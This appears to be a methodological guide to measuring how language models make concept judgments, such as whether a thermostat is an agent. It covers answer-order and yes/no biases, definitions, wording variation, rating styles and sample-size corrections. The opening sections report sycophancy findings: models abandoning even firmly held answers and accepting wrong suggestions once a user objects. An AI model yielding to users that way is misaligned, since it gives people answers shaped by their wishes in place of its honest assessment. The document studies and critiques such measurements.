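In log-odds, the ideal response to a hint is to add a fixed amount (log 27, or about 3.3, in the example) however firmly the model holds its answer. Firmly held answers should therefore survive hints that overturn weakly held ones. Models behaved roughly this way when the suggestion came with the question, but OLMo-2 abandoned all of its firmest answers after an objection, which Yao and colleagues reasonably call compliance. A suggestion from a stranger who is almost always wrong should not make a model more likely to choose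 the suggested option, yet no suggestion in their study made a model less likely to choose it.

In concept judgments, a hint can be relevant evidence, because a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it. If a prompt reports that most people call thermostats agents, a model that moves toward "yes" may be responding to that evidence. The user's hope for a "yes" is not evidence of how people use the word. Which hints should move the answer depends on whether the evaluator is asking about ordinary usage or about something usage cannot settle.

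### Two confounds in a sycophancy benchmark

SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than after. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Gupta, Jindal and colleagues point out that an objection made in advance has to name an alternative answer, while SycEval's two mildest objections after the answer named none. The benchmark therefore changed both the timing of the objection and whether it named an alternative, so the difference it reported may not be due to timing alone.

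Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, in which the user objects after the model answers and names an alternative. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model's final answer matched the user's.

| Model and format | Naming an alternative | Objecting before instead of after, alternative named in both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
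| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free replies | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, free replies | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an alternative had a clear effect in every row, reaching 49.5 points for Llama's free replies with the mildest objection. When both versions named an alternative, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five rows. These are small open models, whereas SycEval tested commercial ones, so we can't tell from these results how much of SycEval's published gap came from naming an alternative.

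The other confound is the placement of the instruction that makes replies easy to grade. On 36 shared questions, moving a request for a single letter from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5 3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3 4B 7.8 points less often. The wording of the request also changed slightly. When the researchers tested free replies, they moved the sentence without changing its wording, and Llama 3.1 8B gave in 5.1 points less often while Qwen3 4B showed no meaningful change. Models compared under one placement could therefore rank differently under the other.

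Gupta and colleagues also recommend reporting separately how often models abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. When the user named an alternative after the model had answered, Qwen2.5 3B accepted 77.8% of the correct suggestions and 43.5% of the wrong ones. A combined rate would depend on how many questions the model had initially got right. Evaluators cannot separate the two rates for questions without an answer key, such as the thermostat question.

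## Designing a measurement of a concept judgment

Balancing the questions cancels some influences on a forced choice, but others still affect the average however the evaluator arranges the options.

| Influence | Does balancing remove it from the average? |
|---|---|
| Position of an option | Yes, if every option appears equally often in every position |
| Preference for a letter or number | Yes, if each label stands for each answer equally often |
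| Pull toward "yes" or "no" | Only if the evaluator also asks the opposite question |
| Suggested answer | Partly: following the suggestion cancels if it favours each option in turn, but a shift that either suggestion causes remains |
| Wording and system prompt | No, so the evaluator has to vary them and report the spread |
| Faulty readout | No, so the evaluator has to read a sample of the replies |

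The table omits post-training and reasoning because they are part of the model being measured. If a tuned model rejects thermostats as an instance of the concept and its base model accepts them, the two may judge the concept differently. A system prompt can also be part of the model. Someone studying a company's app should keep its system prompt to get the answers users get, while someone studying the underlying model should vary the prompt.

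Balancing the order of the options makes a model that always picks the same position look neutral, so the design has to record the size of each bias as well as the average judgment.

### Choosing the concept and deciding on a definition

An evaluator may ask a model whether a thermostat is an agent to learn how the model uses the word "agent", whether it can apply someone else's definition, or what it expects most people to say. Each of these goals needs a different prompt. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, recommends stating a definition when it is unclear whether the model will understand the concept. This suits the guide's goal of predicting human ratings. But when the goal is to measure how the model itself uses a word, the model may apply the supplied definition instead of its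 own, so at least one condition should omit it.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how much a definition changes a model's verdicts. They gave nine tuned models comments from five collections, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful language. Average accuracy was 80.3% when the prompt only named the category and 82.0% when it included the collection's definition. When they swapped in definitions from other collections, the share of comments the models put in the category was 7 to 12 points too low with narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's identity, and 9 to 13 points too high with broad ones. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so high confidence isn't evidence that a definition suits the task.

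The definitions seem to have moved the models' threshold more than their ranking of the comments. The chance that a model ranked a random comment from the category above a random one from outside it was 0.868 without a definition, 0.864 with the right one and 0.849 with the wrong ones. Definitions, examples and automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and 20.8% of those made with over 90% confidence. However, companies deliberately train their models on toxicity, so verdicts about agency might be easier to change.

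For the thermostat, the evaluator could add two conditions with different definitions of an agent. One defines it as anything that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal, which makes the answer almost certainly "yes". The other defines it as a being that acts on its own beliefs, which makes the answer almost certainly "no". If the model gives the same answer under both, it is not applying the definitions.

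It also helps to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what makes something an agent. Casanova and colleagues asked models for their own account of each category and measured how similar it was to the supplied definition. Models whose account was closer tended to be more accurate on that collection (a correlation of 0.41 after removing differences between collections). A model's account can show which sense of "agent" it uses, but is weak evidence about any particular judgment.

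### Several items and several wordings

The test needs perhaps twenty items besides the thermostat, such as an adult human, a dog, an ant colony, a chess program, a company, a river and a pebble. Some should be clear cases, to detect a model that always gives the same verdict, and some should be borderline, because response biases show most there.

Each question should go to the model as a new request, since earlier answers can influence later ones. When a prompt contains many items, Conde and colleagues suggest presenting the list in two orders and comparing the ratings. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the items are probably affecting one another.

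Different wordings of a question must have the same meaning. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires them to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. Wordings that meet these requirements may still differ in meaning, for example "counts as an agent" and "is an agent", so people who have not seen the results should judge whether they are equivalent.

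*GYROval* gave 20 models 224 value dilemmas without correct answers and varied the model's role in them. On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 57.3% of the time when acting on a user's behalf and 79.7% when judging someone else's behaviour. Changing the role in this way changes the task, so an evaluator should report results for each role separately instead of averaging them.

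### The thermostat in four versions

Suppose an evaluator asks whether the thermostat counts as an agent and, separately, whether it *fails* to count as one. The evaluator presents each question with the options in both orders and samples many answers to each version. Endorsement is the share of answers that class the thermostat as an agent, which for the second question is the share of "no" answers. The figures are invented.

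| Endorsement of "agent" | "Yes" first | "No" first |
|---|---|---|
| Does a thermostat count as an agent? | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Does a thermostat fail to count as an agent? | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The average is the best estimate of the stance:

mean endorsement = (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.55

The pulls come from the same answers, counted differently. The model said "yes" in 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 of its answers, an average of 0.30. On a scale from −1 (never) to +1 (always), this becomes:

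pull toward "yes" = 2 × 0.30 − 1 = −0.40

It chose whichever option came first in 0.40, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.80 of its answers, an average of 0.55:

pull toward the first option = 2 × 0.55 − 1 = +0.10

These are the word and position parts from Huang's work on moral dilemmas.

An evaluator who used only the top left version would report that the model rejects thermostats by 60 to 40, and one who used only the bottom right would report that it accepts them by 80 to 20. Reversing the options doesn't resolve the difference, because it gives 0.35 for one question and 0.75 for the other. All four versions are needed to show that the model is nearly undecided and has a strong tendency to say "no".

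Recording only the most likely answer would lose most of this information. That answer is "no" in every version, so mean endorsement would be 0.50, the pull toward "yes" would be −1, and the pull toward the first option would be 0.

The evaluator can also use the four figures to check whether the pulls simply add to the stance. If they do, both columns should have the same average, and here both average 0.55. If the averages differed clearly, the evaluator should report the four versions separately. Pulls also shrink as endorsement approaches 0 or 1, so some evaluators may prefer to average log-odds, which gives 0.56 in this example.

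The word "fail" sounds slightly critical, and Huang's results changed with the way the question was reversed. A second reversed question, such as "Is it a mistake to call a thermostat an agent?", would show whether the result depends on that word.

To test whether the pull of −0.40 applies to the word "yes" or to any affirmative verdict, the evaluator can repeat the questions with A and B as the answers, as Huang did. This adds eight versions, for a total of twelve.

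Leaving the order of the options unbalanced is risky even when a test has many items. In *GYROval*, an automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. The main run never changed the order, so a model that tended to choose the second option would have looked more secular and emancipative than it was. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but its sample size and results were not preserved.

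### System prompts, base models and abstention

Twenty items in five wordings and twelve versions make 1,200 prompts. The evaluator should run them with no system prompt, after checking that the software doesn't insert one, and with at least one generic system prompt. A study of a product should also run them with the product's own system prompt. The evaluator has to calculate the pulls separately for each of these conditions, because a system prompt may change a pull without changing the stance, or the reverse.

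A comparison of base and tuned models needs to test both kinds with plain text and with the chat template, to separate the effect of tuning from that of format. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two concepts was more similar to a third, drawing on 128 concepts such as "lion" and "banjo". They then built a map of the concepts from each model's 35,000 answers. The tuned models' maps matched a map of human judgments better than the base models' maps did. But the base models' prompts ended in "Answer:", while the tuned models got their chat templates where appropriate, so the format may account for some of the difference.

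Their task has an advantage for concept research because the model doesn't have to answer "yes" or "no". An evaluator could ask whether a thermostat acts more like a dog or a pebble. The answers would show where the thermostat falls relative to the other items, but not whether the model calls it an agent.

The design should also include the open question and an "it depends" option, and record refusals and unreadable replies as separate categories. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a study of values, treated unreadable replies as missing and drew a conclusion about a model only if at least 80% of its replies were usable in each of four collections of scenarios. Of the 35 model configurations tested, 15 of them base models, 18 lacked usable data for comparing ratings with choices. The study reported these as unmeasured, which is more honest than recording them as having no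 preference.

### Checking the choice against ratings and free text

Researchers can also ask a model to rate how far a thermostat is an agent. Chetvergov and colleagues compared ratings, forced choices and free replies on the same 5,144 situations. The models rated each possible response on its own and later chose between two of them. In the typical configuration with usable data, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. Ten of the 17 configurations passed all the researchers' checks for this effect.

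Free replies matched less well. When the researchers reduced each model's answers to a ranking of ten basic values, the typical correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free replies, and 0.43 between ratings and free replies. The scoring program added to the uncertainty. One program found at least one value in 53.1% of the replies, while four others found one in at least 96% of the same replies. Huang found a much closer match on the moral dilemmas, where the free replies only had to state which of two actions the model would take. For the thermostat, the free question should likewise ask for a verdict, so that the reply needs little interpretation.

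Ratings have response biases too. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 tuned models. Such questionnaires mix statements like "I worry about things" with reversed ones like "I keep my cool". If F is the average rating of the ordinary statements, R the average rating of the reversed ones and m the middle of the scale, then:

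trait = m + ½ × (F − R)

bias = ½ × (F + R) − m

Suppose a model rates its agreement with "A thermostat counts as an agent" at 2.6 out of 5 and with "A thermostat falls short of being an agent" at 2.2. Its stance is the midpoint plus half the difference between the ratings, 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, which slightly favours counting a thermostat as an agent. Its bias is the average rating minus the midpoint, 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, which is a tendency to disagree with either statement. The first rating alone would suggest that the model leans against counting a thermostat as an agent.

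People who scored high on the ordinary statements tended to score low on the reversed ones (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits), while models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other (+0.61 to +0.81). The researchers estimate that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. These percentages describe differences between respondents, so they would also be high if the models had nearly the same personality, and they don't show how much of any one model's answer is bias.

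A test can look reliable just because a model gives similar answers whatever the statements say. On questionnaires with few or no reversed statements, standard reliability scores for the models' answers reached 0.85 to 0.96, but on balanced questionnaires the consistency fell to about zero. If a model gives similar answers to twenty statements that all favour calling things agents, that consistency is weak evidence that it holds that view.

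### Rating style and individuality

Suppose one model rates the thermostat's agency at 6 out of 10 and the others average 3. It may think unusually well of thermostats, or it may give everything high ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these possibilities in 74.9 million ratings, which ten open models gave to over 100,000 words on 14 scales such as concreteness and morality. They divided each rating into parts:

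rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + noise

The "word" part is the models' shared tendency to rate a word high or low, and the "model" part is one model's general tendency to rate high or low. The "word × model" part is the difference between a model's rating of a particular word and the rating those two parts predict. If all ratings average 4, thermostats average 1 below that and this model averages 1 above it, we would expect the model to rate the thermostat at 4. Its actual rating is 6, so the "word × model" part is 2 points.

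Judgments shared across models accounted for 32.1% of the variation on average, and each model's individual judgments of particular words accounted for 16.9%. The individual share ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's individual judgments on one scale could also be predicted better from its own individual judgments on the other scales than from those of other models, so they were not random quirks of a single scale.

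This method works only if every model rates every item. Ratings of the thermostat alone can't distinguish a lenient rater from a model with a special view of thermostats. Even with many items, a model's generally low ratings in a study of agency may reflect either a habit of giving low numbers or a strict standard for the word "agent", which is not a bias. The reversed statements help separate the two, because a habit of giving low numbers lowers ratings of both the original and reversed statements, while a strict standard lowers only ratings of the original ones.

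### Repeated answers are not new items

Most models in *GYROval* answered each scenario 30 times, which gives 6,750 answers per model from 225 rows (one scenario appeared twice). At temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives its likeliest answer, the repeats were almost identical. The standard correction divides the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

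The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of repeats and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 30 repeats and the typical ρ of 0.985, it is 1 + 29 × 0.985 = 29.6, so the repeats added almost no information and the 6,750 answers are worth about 228 independent ones.

*GYROval* therefore resamples items. In each round, it draws as many items as the set contains, with replacement, keeps all the answers to each drawn item, and recalculates the result. The middle 95% of the results from 2,000 rounds forms the confidence interval. Models can also duplicate each other, as two of the twenty did by giving identical answers on all 214 scenarios for which they had usable replies.

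Resampling items treats them as a sample from a larger population. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the population of similar questions. An average over twenty household devices may be reported as a result for those twenty or for household devices in general, and the more general claim needs a wider confidence interval.

Wordings are a sample too. For one model under fixed settings, a simplified form of Messing's formula is:

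variance of the average = I/N + W/V + IW/(N × V) + E/(N × V × R)

N, V and R are the numbers of items, wordings and repeats. I is the variance between items, W the variance between wordings, IW the variance from wordings that affect some items more than others, and E the variance between repeats. In an invented case with I = 0.09, W = 0.01, IW = 0.02 and E = 0.12, an evaluator can spend 400 requests in several ways:

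| Design | Standard error if all 400 answers were independent | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 1 wording, 40 repeats | 0.024 | 0.146 |
| 10 items, 4 wordings, 10 repeats | 0.024 | 0.111 |
| 50 items, 8 wordings, 1 repeat | 0.024 | 0.058 |

Errors in real studies are similar but smaller. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On MMLU, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of requests first for more questions and then for more wordings.

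In these cases, wording itself contributed only 2.7% of the variance of the average on MMLU and under 0.5% in the safety test, where the choice of the model that judged the replies contributed 43.8%. These small shares are reassuring for averages over many items, but not for a single verdict. If the claim is about thermostats only, the item is fixed, so I drops out and N is 1. With the invented figures, 400 repeats of one wording then give a standard error of 0.174, while 40 wordings with ten repeats each give 0.032. The evaluator should therefore mainly add items when the claim is about a class of things, and wordings when it is about one thing. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors, to find out which contribute most of the variance before spending the budget.

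### People given the same changes

Wording affects people's answers too, so it may seem unfair to expect a model to be steadier than people. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compared the two by making the same changes to instructions for people and for five open models, none newer than 2024. The tasks were to rate how offensive a comment was and to name the emotion in a text. Ten people answered for each combination of text and instruction, nobody saw two versions of the same task, and each model answered 100 times.

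The researchers measured how far each change to the original instruction moved the answers, where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but the figure for people is high largely because ten answers are a noisy sample. Comparing each change with a trivial one, such as a different conjunction in the list of answers, is more informative.

| Change to the instructions | People | Models |
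|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Offensiveness: labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Emotion: different conjunction | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Emotion: synonyms for the labels | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.48 |

Renaming the emotions changed both people's and models' answers. Reversing the labels affected models much more than people, though a test pooled over all the comments did detect an effect on people. The objection is therefore partly right, but it is a reason to balance the questions for people as well as models.

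People's answers can also help decide which wordings are equivalent. If a new wording changes people's answers as well as models', it has probably changed the question, but if only the models' answers change, the models are more likely responding to its form. Comparisons between a model and the public should use the same wordings for both, since Li and colleagues found that the two groups' answers tended to be closer when their instructions matched.

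For such comparisons, Conde and colleagues use agreement between groups of people as the standard, and consider a correlation of about 0.8 or 0.9 reliable. They prefer newly collected human ratings because a model may have seen published ones in training. A model that falls below this standard predicts people's ratings poorly, but it may still have a consistent concept of its own.

### A cheaper version for closed models

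When a company provides token probabilities, an evaluator can use them instead of repeated sampling. If a model gives a rating of 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4, its average rating is 4.3, which takes one request to find. Without probabilities, the evaluator has to sample written answers, and should use the requests to test different versions before repeating any. In an earlier test that *GYROval* cites, balancing the order instead of adding repeats at the same cost raised GPT-4's agreement with the reference verdicts from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%.

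A basic study could use twenty items, five wordings and the four yes/no versions, with one sampled answer per combination, for a total of 400 requests. Sending 40 of the prompts a second time would show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The letter labels can be tested later, in a smaller study of the borderline items. The requests should go through the API, not a chat website.

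This design would distinguish clear cases such as dogs and pebbles, but 20 answers per item are too few for a close case. If the evaluator is mainly interested in the thermostat, forty wordings in four versions each would take 160 requests. With the variances assumed above, the standard error would be 0.039, and a mean endorsement of 0.55 would have a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.63. Because that interval includes 0.5, the evaluator still could not say which side the model favours.

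### What to report

- the items, every wording, any definition, and who checked that the wordings were equivalent
- the model version, date, access path, system prompt (including any default), chat template, temperature and reasoning setting
- the readout, and the shares of refusals, unreadable replies and "it depends" answers
- endorsement in each version, as well as the mean and the pulls toward "yes", the first option and any letter
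- how often the answer changed on identical prompts, and the flip rate when only the order changed
- the numbers of items, wordings and repeats, and which of them the confidence interval treats as a sample
- the results from ratings and free text, including any that disagree with the forced choice
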